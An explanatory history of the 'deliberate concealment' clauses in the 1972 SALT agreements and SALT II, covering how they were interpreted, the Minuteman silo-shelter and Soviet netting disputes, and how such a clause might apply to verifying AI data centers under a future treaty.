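# Treaty Bans on Deliberate Concealment and Their Application to AI Data Centers

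## Verification from a distance, from missile silos to data centers

A ban on deliberate concealment is an arms control treaty rule that forbids each party from hiding its weapons on purpose from the satellites, radars and other sensors its rival uses to check compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union first accepted such a ban in May 1972, in two agreements on nuclear missiles and missile defenses, and versions of it reappeared in later treaties between them. At the time, neither country admitted the other's inspectors, so each relied heavily on photographs to check that the other was obeying the missile limits, and camouflage could make those photographs useless.

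In recent years, writers on AI policy have asked whether states could limit the development of powerful AI systems by treaty, and how anyone would check compliance. Developers train and run these systems in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized chips. At first sight, a data center seems like something a satellite could find, so the ban on deliberate concealment in arms control treaties is an obvious rule to borrow. How well it would work for data centers depends a good deal on why the ban took the form it did.

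### Limits that outsiders could check

From 1946 to 1970, American negotiators insisted that arms agreements include some form of on-site inspection. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the United States considered a promise to disarm without controls an empty gesture. Soviet negotiators usually answered that inspection before general and complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage. *The Faces of Verification*, a RAND Corporation paper (Perry, 1977), traces this impasse through talks on nuclear tests, troop cuts in Europe and weapons in space. President Eisenhower's "open skies" proposal would have let each country photograph the other's territory from the air, but the Soviet government called it legalized espionage, according to an article in the CIA's declassified files.

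Moscow also had less to gain from inspections than Washington did, because the United States concealed little. Soviet inspectors would have learned little new there, while American inspectors would have learned a lot in the closed Soviet society. Perry doubts that Washington would have accepted real inspection in the end either, since it would have meant letting Soviet officials go from silo to silo and look under the nose cones.

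Photography from orbit offered a way around all this. The first successful American reconnaissance satellite, part of the CORONA program, returned film in August 1960. Its pictures were coarse but covered enormous areas, and analysts could pick out buildings, submarines and aircraft in them. A second program, GAMBIT, followed in 1963 and photographed a small number of targets in detail. By 1968, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, American intelligence was confident enough to state that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the previous year. Analysts reasoned that CORONA would have shown one.

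That confidence rested on the weapons of the day. ICBMs sat in silos, reinforced shafts that had to be dug in the open. Missile submarines were large and came into port. Missile defenses needed big radars, which cameras could photograph and whose transmissions could be detected. As early as 1965, some American officials concluded that they could verify limits on these systems without inspectors. Paul Warnke, then an assistant secretary of defense, publicly suggested this in October 1967. From July 1968 the US government was privately ready to accept verification without inspectors, but it officially kept asking for inspection until 1970, when the Soviet side refused to discuss it further.

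The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969, therefore produced limits on things that could be counted in photographs. For offensive weapons, the unit was the launcher, meaning a silo or a submarine tube. William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the American delegation, gave senators the counts in July 1972, in testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* (1973). He said the United States had about 1,700 launchers on land and at sea throughout, while the Soviet Union went from 1,200 or 1,300 when the talks began to around 2,000 less than two years later. Van Cleave thought the resulting agreement was a bad one, but he treated the counts as settled facts.

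The other half of the bargain was a limit on missile defenses. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, told Congress that this limit would reduce the incentive to build more missiles. Burr (2001) explains in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that nationwide defenses on both sides would push each to add missiles and warheads to get through them, which would then push each to add more defenses.

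The 1972 agreements mostly left out what sensors could not see. They postponed dealing with MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads aimed at different targets. Perry calls the ability of outside sensors to tell such a missile from a similar one with a single warhead "nonexistent". Perry thought a total ban on land-mobile ICBMs might be checkable, because a single sighting would prove a violation, but a numerical limit probably would not be. The National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the American satellites, was itself uneasy. One of its officers wrote during the talks that its representative needed to "temper the optimism" of everyone else involved.

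### How "national technical means" got its name

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own satellites, radars, signal receivers and other sensors, which it uses to check another state's compliance with a treaty without entering that state's territory. Both governments deliberately kept the term vague.

The term "national technical means" grew out of talks on banning nuclear tests. Perry finds the phrase "existing means of detection" in the discussions of 1961 and says it became "national technical means" in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, with the Soviet side supplying the word "technical". If Perry means the treaty's text, the date looks like a mistake, because that text has no article on verification and the term entered treaty language with SALT. The Soviet view of satellites had reversed by 1963. In 1960 Soviet commentators still called intelligence-gathering from orbit unlawful,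 but in July 1963 Premier Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister that satellites could replace on-site inspection for a test ban.

Neither government discussed its reconnaissance satellites in public, though a treaty would depend on them. In May 1969 the head of NASA proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite solely to check compliance, so that the secret ones could stay secret. The administration rejected the idea and relied on the euphemism "national technical means" instead. Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 provides that each party shall use the national technical means "at its disposal", consistently with generally recognized principles of international law, but does not define them. Soviet negotiators had indicated in 1970 that they distinguished permissible means from espionage, but their only example of espionage was the U-2 spy plane.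 Perry writes that the American delegation did not inquire too closely.

Article XII then added two duties. The first, non-interference, forbids each side to attack, blind or jam the other's national technical means, for example by jamming a satellite's receiver. The second forbids deliberate concealment from those means, such as covering a missile with a net to hide it from a satellite.

The Federation of American Scientists noticed that the US Defense Department dropped "NTM" from its dictionary between the May and June 2019 editions, and that an Army manual had replaced the term with "National Reconnaissance Office overhead systems". Arms control specialists still use the old term.

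### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting observations of another country's forces, and verification means judging from those observations whether the country is keeping its promises. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) places both within a longer process. The treaty's language defines what is allowed, sensors and inspectors gather data, and analysts sort the data and resolve what ambiguities they can. Political leaders then decide whether what remains amounts to a violation and how to respond. The report describes the decision about compliance as essentially political. In the United States, different agencies write the monitoring and verification assessments. When a president sends a treaty to the Senate, the State Department provides the verification assessment, and the intelligence agencies usually give Congress one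 on monitoring (*The Foreign Service Journal*, 2009).

Monitoring can show what a country has built, but verifying compliance also requires an agreed limit to judge it against. In the mid-1970s the United States could see that new Soviet missiles were larger than the ones they replaced. It had unilaterally stated how much growth it would accept, but the Soviet Union had never agreed to that limit. When asked whether the larger missiles were a clear violation, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger said they violated "our interpretation of our unilateral statement" and doubted that this bound the Soviets.

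No one expects verification to catch every violation. The United States has judged it by whether the country could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset it. The main fear is breakout, in which a party rushes to acquire a prohibited capability before others can respond. Perry adds a problem that outsiders tend to overlook. To stop a violation, a government may have to reveal that it knows about it, and in doing so reveal how it knows.

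### The treaties and their status

Six agreements come up repeatedly in the history of concealment rules. The dates are those of signature.

| Agreement | What it limited | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile defenses: two sites with 100 interceptors each, reduced to one site in 1974 | No. Ended June 2002 after US withdrawal |
| Interim Agreement (1972) | Numbers of ICBM and submarine missile launchers | No. A five-year agreement that ran out in 1977 |
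| SALT II (1979) | Long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, to 2,250 a side | No. Never entered into force |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Eliminated ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range | No. Ended August 2019 after US withdrawal |
| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers a side | No. Expired December 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads a side | No. Expired February 2026 |

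President Carter asked the Senate to set SALT II aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments pledged to observe its terms. President Reagan dropped it as a standard for American forces in May 1986, according to a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association. The ABM Treaty lasted far longer. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001 so that the United States could develop and test missile defenses freely, according to NTI, a nonproliferation organization. The first Trump administration withdrew the United States from the INF Treaty, as the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2021) notes.

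The end of New START left the two countries without a bilateral limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Moscow had offered to keep the numerical limits temporarily, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China. Six months later, the two sides were not talking, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ (Kommersant) in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). On November 19, 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The concealment clauses in these six agreements therefore bind nobody today. They are precedents, and a similar clause for AI would be a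 new obligation.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it limps

Large-scale AI computing, like a missile force, is hard to hide. Its size is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, so a chip that does two and a half times the work counts as 2.5. The conversion is rough because the ratio between two chips changes with the type of calculation. NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Such a site needs a large building, a high-capacity electrical connection and cooling equipment, much of it outdoors.

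The chips are also scarce, in that few companies can make the best ones. Inspectors of civil nuclear power concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in building a bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers a similar accounting system for advanced AI chips. This parallel is also imperfect, because chips in a crate don't emit the radiation that helps inspectors find nuclear material.

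Ownership is a larger difference. A missile silo belongs to the government that signed the treaty and has one use. Data centers mostly belong to companies, which use them to run paying customers' work and have trade secrets to protect. Baker does not consider this a fatal problem, because nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy facilities, many of which are also commercial. But that precedent comes from civil nuclear safeguards, which depend on declarations and visiting inspectors, and SALT used neither. The safeguards' record also matters for any rule about hiding, because the earlier version of the system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

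The hardest difference is that the danger, if there is one, lies in what the chips compute. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in AI training. If 100,000 of them run for 90 days at 40 percent of that peak, they complete about 3 × 10²⁶ operations:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

An owner could use all of that to train one very capable model, answer customers' questions, or simulate the weather, and the building would look much the same from orbit. This is a worse form of the MIRV problem. Negotiators in 1972 could at least say that a missile with one warhead was dangerous enough to be worth counting, whereas much of what a data center does is harmless or useful. A treaty that relied on national technical means alone could perhaps cap capacity in H100-equivalents, as SALT capped launchers, but it could not distinguish permitted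 from forbidden computing.

Baker proposes putting verification mechanisms on the chips themselves and having inspectors confirm that nobody has tampered with them. He argues that enough preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to ones that nuclear arms control managed. The preparation needed is substantial. In 2023, methods for checking chips without exposing their owners' data still needed research, and Baker expected states to tolerate less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons because they were less worried about AI's risks.

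### Concealment, dispersal and hardening

A state can protect an AI project from a rival in several ways, and the 1972 rule dealt with only one of them, deliberate concealment. The term covers measures taken on purpose to hinder verification by national technical means. Baker's example from the missile treaties is a net over a mobile missile. The term does not cover ordinary secrecy, such as keeping visitors out of a building, or normal working practices that happen to block the view.

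Dispersal means spreading equipment across many sites so that no single strike or inspection can reach all of it. A company that moved its 100,000 H100-equivalents into twenty rented halls would have dispersed them, even if it published all twenty addresses.

Hardening means building or burying a facility so that it survives physical attack. It need not conceal the facility. Missile silos, the standard example, were among the easiest things to count, but Perry lists their blast resistance among the qualities that visible dimensions reveal little about. Protection against theft and hacking is a separate subject, usually called security.

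One project can involve more than one of these. A data center inside a mountain is hardened, and it is also concealed if the owner chose the mountain, or disguised the entrance and the power lines, to defeat a rival's sensors. Dispersal gives a verifier more sites to find and watch, even if nobody hides anything. It can also make hiding easier, because small installations attract less notice than one large one. Perry saw a similar problem in mobile missiles, which could travel by ordinary road and rail, and thought it far from certain that anyone would notice a carefully masked deployment. SALT's verifiers could largely tolerate hardening, but it is a central problem under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence arrangement in which rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. To make that threat, they need sites that they can still damage.

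## What the SALT treaties meant by deliberate concealment

Both agreements of May 1972 contain the concealment rule in almost identical words. In Article XII(3) of the ABM Treaty and Article V(3) of the Interim Agreement, each party promises to avoid "deliberate concealment measures" that "impede" the other side when it uses national technical means to verify compliance with that agreement. The rule's second and last sentence narrows the promise: "This obligation shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices." The *SALT I Text* from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies includes the statements that the two delegations agreed on alongside the Interim Agreement, none of which defines deliberate concealment.

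### Five conditions

A measure broke the rule only if it was deliberate, concealed something, and impeded the use of national technical means to verify compliance with the agreement itself.

The word "deliberate" can be read broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, a state breaks the rule when it covers something on purpose and the cover happens to block a satellite's view. On the narrow reading, it breaks the rule only when it puts up the cover in order to block the view. The broad reading could therefore apply to the roof of any factory or shipyard, since roofs are built on purpose. The closing sentence fits this reading somewhat better, because most industrial roofs would need no exemption on the narrow one. The United States nevertheless relied on the purpose of its covers when its own conduct was questioned. It defended covers over its missile silos as protection from the weather,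 according to a State Department report reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

Concealing something means hiding it from a sensor that would otherwise detect it. A net or tarpaulin can do this, as can a disguise, such as a shed that makes a launcher look like a barn. A closed silo also hides the missile inside, but silos were a normal way to base missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited the silos themselves.

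A cover can "impede" verification without preventing it. The Interim Agreement let the parties enlarge a silo's dimensions by no more than 10 to 15 percent, so a silo five meters across could grow by at most 50 to 75 centimeters. With a net over the opening, analysts might still count the silo but not measure it that closely. Whether a cover impedes verification also depends on what the other side's sensors can do. Both governments kept this secret, so a state that put up a light roof might not know whether it had blocked anything.

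The fourth condition, that the verification be by national technical means, came up in a Senate hearing in September 1979. The witnesses were Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner to the Standing Consultative Commission, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal. The commission was a joint US-Soviet body that discussed compliance privately in Geneva. Senator Frank Church asked how the Soviet Union could check that old American missile silos, which the government had emptied and sold, were out of use. Graybeal said Soviet officials could use their satellites, read the county records, or drive out to the silos and walk up to them. Buchheim agreed, but said the Soviets would insist on national technical means and would never admit that the treaties provided for verification by looking at *Time* magazine. By the same logic, a government that closed its county records or kept reporters away did not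 breach the concealment rule.

Finally, each agreement banned only concealment that affected the checking of its own limits. The ABM Treaty limited interceptor missiles, their launchers and their radars, while the Interim Agreement limited launchers for ICBMs and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. Neither limited tanks, so an army could cover its tanks with nets without breaching either agreement.

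### The exemption for current practices

In 1972, much of the work on strategic weapons already took place indoors. The Soviet Union assembled missile submarines in large covered halls, so satellites could photograph a hull only after the yard had moved it outside. Without the paragraph's closing sentence, the United States could have argued that every such hall was a concealment measure. The sentence allowed yards to keep building submarines in their existing halls, even if this prevented satellites from photographing the work. In its letter submitting both agreements to President Nixon, the State Department (1972) wrote that the paragraph "expressly permits" current practices to continue.

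The exemption covered only current practices. A yard that had always finished its submarines in the open could not automatically claim it after building a roof over the quay. American negotiators evidently worried about this. On May 20, 1972, six days before the signing, their delegation formally emphasized the importance of Article V, "in particular" as it applied to "fitting out or berthing submarines". Fitting out is the work done on a submarine after the hull leaves the construction hall. At the fitting-out quay, and later at its base, the submarine lies in the water, where its missile hatches can be counted in photographs taken from above.

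The exemption let shipyards keep their roofs. This hindered verification less than it might seem, because the counting rules applied when a submarine was out where verifiers could see it. Above a set number of submarine launchers, 740 for the Soviet Union, each new one had to replace an old launcher. A side had to start dismantling the old launcher when the new submarine began sea trials, which Graybeal explained meant when it left port, not when it moved around inside. SALT II made the idea a general rule in Article VI, printed in NTI's *SALT II Text* (1979). Launchers on submarines counted from the start of sea trials, and most other weapons that came from a plant counted once they had left final assembly.

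Counting submarines as they left the construction halls was not foolproof either. In 1975 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to report six submarine launchers above the 740 mark, but the Soviets reported 23. Raymond McCrory, who ran the CIA's SALT support staff, told the senators that his analysts had noted one more submarine that could have begun its trials. They later confirmed the Soviet figure. Article III of the Interim Agreement also froze submarines "under construction", which cameras could not count while they were inside a hall. A protocol therefore set ceilings of 62 modern missile submarines with 950 launchers for the Soviet Union, and 44 with 710 for the United States.

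### Who wanted the clause

The two delegations negotiated the ABM Treaty "article by article, word by word", as Burr put it. But neither the State Department's letter explaining the concealment clause nor the treaty texts identify the side that proposed it.

The United States probably requested the ban on concealment and accepted the exemption for current practices in exchange. It depended on satellites to observe the Soviet Union, a closed country, and it was the American delegation that made a formal statement about covered facilities. Graybeal later listed the clause among three significant benefits of SALT I for monitoring and compliance. He told the senators that the Soviets considered secrecy a national asset and expected something in return for giving up any significant part of it. American negotiators had learned this at a 1958 conference on surprise attack.

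The exemption was also useful to the United States, which was converting silos for the new Minuteman III missile and submarines for the new Poseidon missile. The words "conversion" and "overhaul" describe that work at least as well as they describe work in Soviet shipyards. In its letter to the president, the State Department assured him that the Interim Agreement allowed both programs.

The record is clearer about a related American concession on land-mobile ICBMs. The United States wanted to ban these missiles because they would be hard to verify. According to a history of the Interim Agreement posted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the Soviet Union answered that neither side had any, so a freeze should not apply to them, and it also opposed banning them in a later agreement. On May 20, the day of the statement on submarines, the American delegation withdrew its proposal "in the interest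 of concluding the Interim Agreement". It said only that it would consider deploying such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The United States therefore got a general promise against concealment, but no limit on the land-based missile that was easiest to hide. Neither statement mentions the other's subject, so there is no sign that the delegations traded one for the other.

The Soviet side had not agreed to the statement on submarines, which weakened it. Graybeal told the committee that unilateral statements did not bind the Soviets and that silence in reply to one did not mean consent. Senator John Glenn suggested that a delegation usually makes such a statement after it has failed to get agreement, and Buchheim broadly agreed. American negotiators may therefore have wanted firmer language about submarine berths than they got. Buchheim still thought such statements had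 some value. In at least one dispute, he said, the Soviets had carefully described their conduct in terms consistent with an American statement, without ever referring to it.

Graybeal thought the negotiators were smart not to spell out what deliberate concealment covered. He argued that the other side can design around a precise definition, and that general language leaves more room to challenge what that side does next. A detailed list of forbidden measures would also have revealed to the Soviets which signals American intelligence relied on. Graybeal did want clear definitions of the weapons an agreement limited, so he preferred vagueness mainly about the ways of hiding them. But vagueness also helps an accused country, which can reply that the rule does not cover what it is doing.

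### What SALT II added

Article XV(3) of SALT II, signed in June 1979, repeated the two sentences from 1972. President Carter and General Secretary Brezhnev also signed a set of agreed statements and common understandings, which contained the first agreed definition of deliberate concealment measures: measures "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification by national technical means".

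Under this narrow reading of "deliberate", a measure violates the article only if the state intends it to hinder verification and it actually does. A large workshop roof with no hidden purpose doesn't meet the first condition, and a net that analysts can see through arguably doesn't meet the second.

Under this definition, industrial roofs built with no intent to conceal no longer needed the exemption for current practices. The exemption still protected old practices that were meant to conceal. If builders had chosen a hall's roof in 1965 partly to block American cameras, the hall could stay as it was. Read literally, the repeated word "current" also moved the starting date forward, so a building practice that began in 1975 counted as current under SALT II even though it was new under the 1972 agreements.

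SALT II also settled whether the rule applied to test ranges. In early 1977, American intelligence saw a large net over a test launcher that Soviet crews were converting. The United States objected that the net could keep it from checking compliance with the limit on silo dimensions. The Soviets held that the Interim Agreement did not apply to this activity. The text partly supported them, since the freeze on new launchers excluded test and training launchers. But the agreed statement on dimensions referred to silo launchers in general, and another agreed statement restricted the number of test launchers. The Soviets kept to their position but later removed the net.

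A common understanding in SALT II applied the ban on deliberate concealment to all of the treaty's provisions, including those on testing. The ban covered measures to conceal the association between ICBMs and their launchers during tests. This association mattered because SALT II counted weapons by type. Once a side had developed and tested a launcher for ICBMs with several independently aimed warheads, all its launchers of that type counted toward a ceiling of 820, except those used for tests and training. One test could add a whole type of launcher to a side's total, so that side had a reason to hide which launcher had fired which missile.

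Other statements dealt with encrypted signals from test missiles and with covers over silos, both of which had caused disputes of their own.

### Secrecy, interference and decoys

The 1972 agreements banned deliberate concealment but did not require disclosure. A state could classify a missile's range and refuse to answer questions about it while leaving the launcher visible to satellites. Each side would give the Standing Consultative Commission whatever information it considered necessary, "on a voluntary basis". SALT II went further by requiring the parties to maintain an agreed database of their strategic arms and to notify each other of certain changes. A false or missing entry would have breached those duties without by itself being concealment, and a state that reported every silo truthfully could still have broken the concealment rule by putting a net over one.

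Interference and concealment can both make a photograph useless, but interference is an act against the other side's sensor, while concealment is something a state does to its own weapon or site. The ABM Treaty was the first to forbid interference with another party's national technical means, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*. The State Department's letter gives interference with "a satellite in orbit" as its example of what the treaty prohibited.

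Either kind of obstruction can also happen by accident. The 1972 list of the commission's tasks includes unintended interference but not unintended concealment, although the State Department held that the commission could discuss concealment too. Article XVII of SALT II added questions of "unintended impeding of verification" to the list, according to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. A state whose roof unintentionally blocked the view therefore broke no rule, but it could expect to have to discuss the matter in the commission.

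The 1972 word "concealment" fits dummy missiles badly, because a dummy shows observers something false instead of hiding something real. The word fits better when a state sets out so many dummies that analysts can't find the real launchers. SALT II's definition would cover this more easily, because it includes measures meant to hinder verification and does not require a cover or disguise. Missiles can carry penetration aids, such as decoys that confuse an enemy's missile defenses, and testing them may also confuse the sensors that monitor compliance. The negotiators therefore included an agreed statement that the concealment rule does not preclude these tests.

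### Four cases

Suppose the Soviet Union has placed 120 interceptor missiles around Moscow, where the ABM Treaty allows 100, and crews have pulled tarpaulins over 20 of them and their launchers. Covering them meets all five conditions. A tarpaulin over an ICBM in a storage yard would be a less clear case under the Interim Agreement, which limited launchers but not stored missiles. Covering the missile would impede verification only if it also hid something about the launchers. Putting a tarpaulin on before a storm and taking it off the next morning is not deliberate concealment on the narrow reading of "deliberate", but it might be on the broad reading.

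A factory roof that predates the treaty falls under the exemption if the factory keeps working as before. Because the text protects "practices", two other cases are unclear. If the factory moves work under its old roof that it used to do in the yard outside, that is a new practice even though the roof is old. If it puts up a second hall for the same work, it can argue that assembling weapons indoors was its practice all along. The 1972 text does not settle either case. The likely starting date is May 26, 1972, since both sides agreed to observe the two agreements from the day of signature.

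The most difficult case is a new roof with a real industrial purpose. A northern shipyard might cover its fitting-out quay so that welders can work through the winter. The roof would not be a current practice, and it would hide the missile hatches where the United States had said it wanted to see them. On the broad reading of the 1972 text, the yard would break the rule. Under SALT II, it would do so only if it also meant to hinder verification. Otherwise, the other side could only raise the matter as unintended impeding. If the yard's managers wanted the roof for the welders and the navy wanted it for privacy, the text does not specify how strong the navy's motive must be for the roof to be a violation.

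Camouflaging a weapon that a treaty does not limit is generally lawful. The Soviet Union could have hidden land-mobile ICBMs in a forest without violating the Interim Agreement, which did not cover them. But hiding a legal object can still be a violation if it impedes verification. The ABM Treaty did not limit air-defense radars as such, but it forbade testing them in a missile-defense role, and hiding one during a missile test could make that ban harder to verify. Nets at a missile base could raise a similar problem if analysts could not tell whether they hid a fuel truck or an extra launcher.

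### Judging intent from photographs

A photograph can show that a cover exists, how large it is and when it went up, but analysts have to infer its purpose. Graybeal advised comparing a country's "normal" practices with possible "altered" ones. For example, if a yard has fitted out submarines in the open for ten years and then roofs over the quay just as a new class arrives, the change needs explaining. The timing of a temporary cover could be more revealing. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a crew that covers a launcher only while one is overhead is probably hiding the launcher rather than protecting it from the weather.

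Analysts could also ask whether a cover suits its stated purpose. A winter shelter that stays up all summer is suspicious, as is one far larger than the machinery inside. They could also check whether crews covered everything on a base or only the items that a treaty limited. A pattern across many sites is stronger evidence than a single case. When the United States became worried about Soviet concealment in 1974, it watched whether the practice was spreading across the Soviet missile programs.

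Inferences of this kind can be wrong. In 1973 the United States noticed new silos of an unfamiliar design at several Soviet launch sites. If the silos were for missiles, they violated the freeze on new launchers. The Soviets said they were for launch control and housed equipment and crews for firing missiles kept elsewhere. After gathering more intelligence, the United States agreed and closed the matter in early 1977. Settling the silos' purpose took about four years, even though no one accused the Soviets of hiding them.

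Under a procedure described in the State Department's letter, one party could also raise a question based on what its sensors had detected, and the other would supply information to clarify it. The answer may explain the cover. The other party's later actions are further evidence, but they are seldom conclusive. For example, removing a net does not prove that it was there to hide anything.

Asking about concealment has the drawback Perry pointed out, because a complaint about a net over a silo reveals that someone was measuring the silo from above. Graybeal considered Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring one of the best deterrents to cheating, and he warned against letting the Soviets use the commission to collect intelligence. But he knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had stopped the United States from raising an issue. For ICBM silos, SALT II banned any shelter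 that impeded verification, whatever its purpose, so neither side had to judge the other's intent.

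## How the two sides argued over suspected concealment

SALT II's ban on silo shelters resulted from a Soviet complaint about American construction work. The Soviet Union pressed the complaint for six years, first through diplomats and then in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in Geneva. The United States also complained there about nets and covers at Soviet test ranges and shipyards. A third dispute, over coded data from missile tests, lasted well into the 1980s.

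### A commission with no judge

The American delegation proposed a permanent forum for such questions in the second week of the 1969 SALT talks, long before the two sides had reached an agreement. The two governments created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in December 1972, and it first met in May 1973. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and whatever advisers it wanted. The commissioners took turns presiding and met at least twice a year, and either could ask for an extra session.

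Only the two sides sat on the commission. It could record what they agreed on, but it could not rule that one of them had broken a treaty or impose penalties. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University listed what a dissatisfied government could do instead. It could ask for more talks, demand that the other side put things right, warn that it was watching, threaten to break the same limit itself, or, as a further step, leave the treaty.

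The commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that privacy made the talks fairly candid. He said the word "cheating" came up in the talks, but the Soviets disliked hearing it "out in the street". They complained when American publications speculated about violations before a session in early 1975, and again when Washington released a paper on compliance in February 1978. Privacy also made it harder to reassure the American public. Senator Edmund Muskie remarked that the public would sooner believe a specific charge that nobody specifically answered than a general assurance that all was well.

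Only the president could decide to raise a complaint. Intelligence analysts reported what they had seen, an interagency group judged whether it raised a compliance question, and a senior panel reviewed the serious cases. The Pentagon described this process in a paper for Congress. The White House aide Connor passed the paper on with President Ford's comment that it "may answer responsible critics" (Connor, 1976, *SALT Compliance*). The SCC first heard compliance complaints at a special session that the United States had requested, held in January and February 1975.

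Graybeal, the former commissioner, listed eight American complaints and five Soviet ones, though most of the commission's time went to other work, such as procedures for dismantling old launchers. Buchheim said the Soviets insisted on roughly equal numbers and would find something for the Americans to defend if their own conduct was getting too much attention. Some Soviet complaints were probably raised just to even the count. Graybeal considered only one Soviet complaint, about concealment, "real and legitimate".

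### The shelters over Minuteman silos

Minuteman was the main American ICBM. From 1962, crews put shelters of 300 or 700 square feet over its silos during construction and modernization. In 1973, according to the State Department's compliance report of July 1979, they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. The Pentagon paper dates the change to 1972. The crews were strengthening silos for the new Minuteman III and, according to the paper, needed steady conditions for welding and curing concrete. Between four and twelve of the large shelters were up at any one time, each for ten days to four weeks depending on the weather.

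The Soviets protested through diplomatic channels in 1973 and in the SCC in January 1975. They argued that the shelters could count as deliberate concealment and that the United States should stop using them. The Americans answered that the shelters were meant to protect the work and had nothing to do with concealment. The State Department's summary of this defense does not include a claim that Soviet satellites could see the work under the shelters.

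The exemption for current practices only partly supported the American position, because the Americans had sheltered silos before but not with shelters this large. The effect on verification is also hard to judge from the number of shelters alone. The twelve shelters covered about 1 percent of the 1,054 American ICBM launchers, but they stood over silos that crews were altering, and the Interim Agreement limited how much a silo could grow. Soviet analysts could presumably measure the opening once a shelter came down, so the shelter delayed that measurement by a few weeks at most, but it permanently hid the work inside.

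In early 1977 the US and Soviet governments confirmed that neither should use silo shelters that impede verification, and the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. The Soviets said that the smaller shelters still hindered their satellites. The Americans replied that they had complied all along and did not need to do anything more. The two sides agreed on the principle but still disagreed about whether a shelter of about 1,400 square feet violated it.

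Soviet negotiators renewed the complaint in November 1978 with a stronger argument. SALT II was going to count launchers for missiles with several warheads separately, and they asked how they could tell a silo for the single-warhead Minuteman II from one for the Minuteman III. They said the shelters made this harder. In March 1975, Kissinger had told Ford and his advisers that the Soviet negotiating position suggested Moscow would not press the United States on that distinction, according to the minutes in the National Security Council's *SALT Compliance* (1975). The United States offered to give up the shelters and stopped using them in May 1979, a month before the signing. The two sides then wrote the ban into SALT II.

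The United States never conceded that the shelters had violated anything, but it changed its practice twice. It made the first change after two years of argument in the SCC. It made the second when it wanted a treaty, and the wider bargain probably influenced that decision more than the wording of the 1972 clause did.

### Nets, hull covers and a rubber submarine

The United States had been watching Soviet efforts to conceal strategic weapons since the 1960s. These efforts grew substantially during 1974, and at the special session the Americans gave three examples and asked the Soviets to stop all three. The first was concealment at missile test ranges, which analysts linked to flight tests of a new mobile ICBM. The second was a cover that hid equipment at a missile-defense test range, and the third was covers over hull sections of missile submarines under construction.

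According to the paper that Connor forwarded, none of this had hindered the United States in verifying any specific provision of the 1972 agreements. Washington was complaining about the trend because it feared the practices would impede verification later if they kept spreading.

The Soviets replied that none of the three examples violated either agreement and denied any expanding pattern. They said that their submarine yards were working as they always had and that American yards also used covers extensively.

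In private, Ford's advisers conceded much of this. When they went through the photographs on March 5, 1975, Ford asked whether a cover at the test site was itself a violation. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, said no. He called it an ambiguity, because the Soviets had never agreed not to develop mobile missiles. Carl Duckett of the CIA added that nets like this one had been up before SALT I, so the Soviets could also claim they were not changing their practices. Ford then asked what had been under a net that the Soviets had removed at another spot. Duckett said there was just a revetment, a walled bay for equipment, and that whatever had stood in it could be moved.

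Kissinger said that the Soviets would unquestionably violate the agreement if they later deployed the new missile under netting. Graybeal said that they had deployed nothing under nets so far. Colby then produced a picture of a rubber dummy submarine, which he guessed was a decoy for bombers. Kissinger said he did not know what the dummy violated.

In April 1975 American analysts concluded that some of the practices had stopped and that concealment no longer seemed to be expanding. The United States closed the subject and said it would not reopen it as long as Soviet conduct stayed consistent with the agreements. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) found that "vigorous pursuit" of the issue in the SCC had halted the expansion.

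That may be right, since the change came within three months of the complaint. But the Pentagon and the State Department reported only the order of events, and crews may have taken covers down because they had finished a phase of testing. The committee also expected the Soviets to continue nearly all their existing concealment under SALT II, so it could claim at most that the complaint had stopped the concealment from growing.

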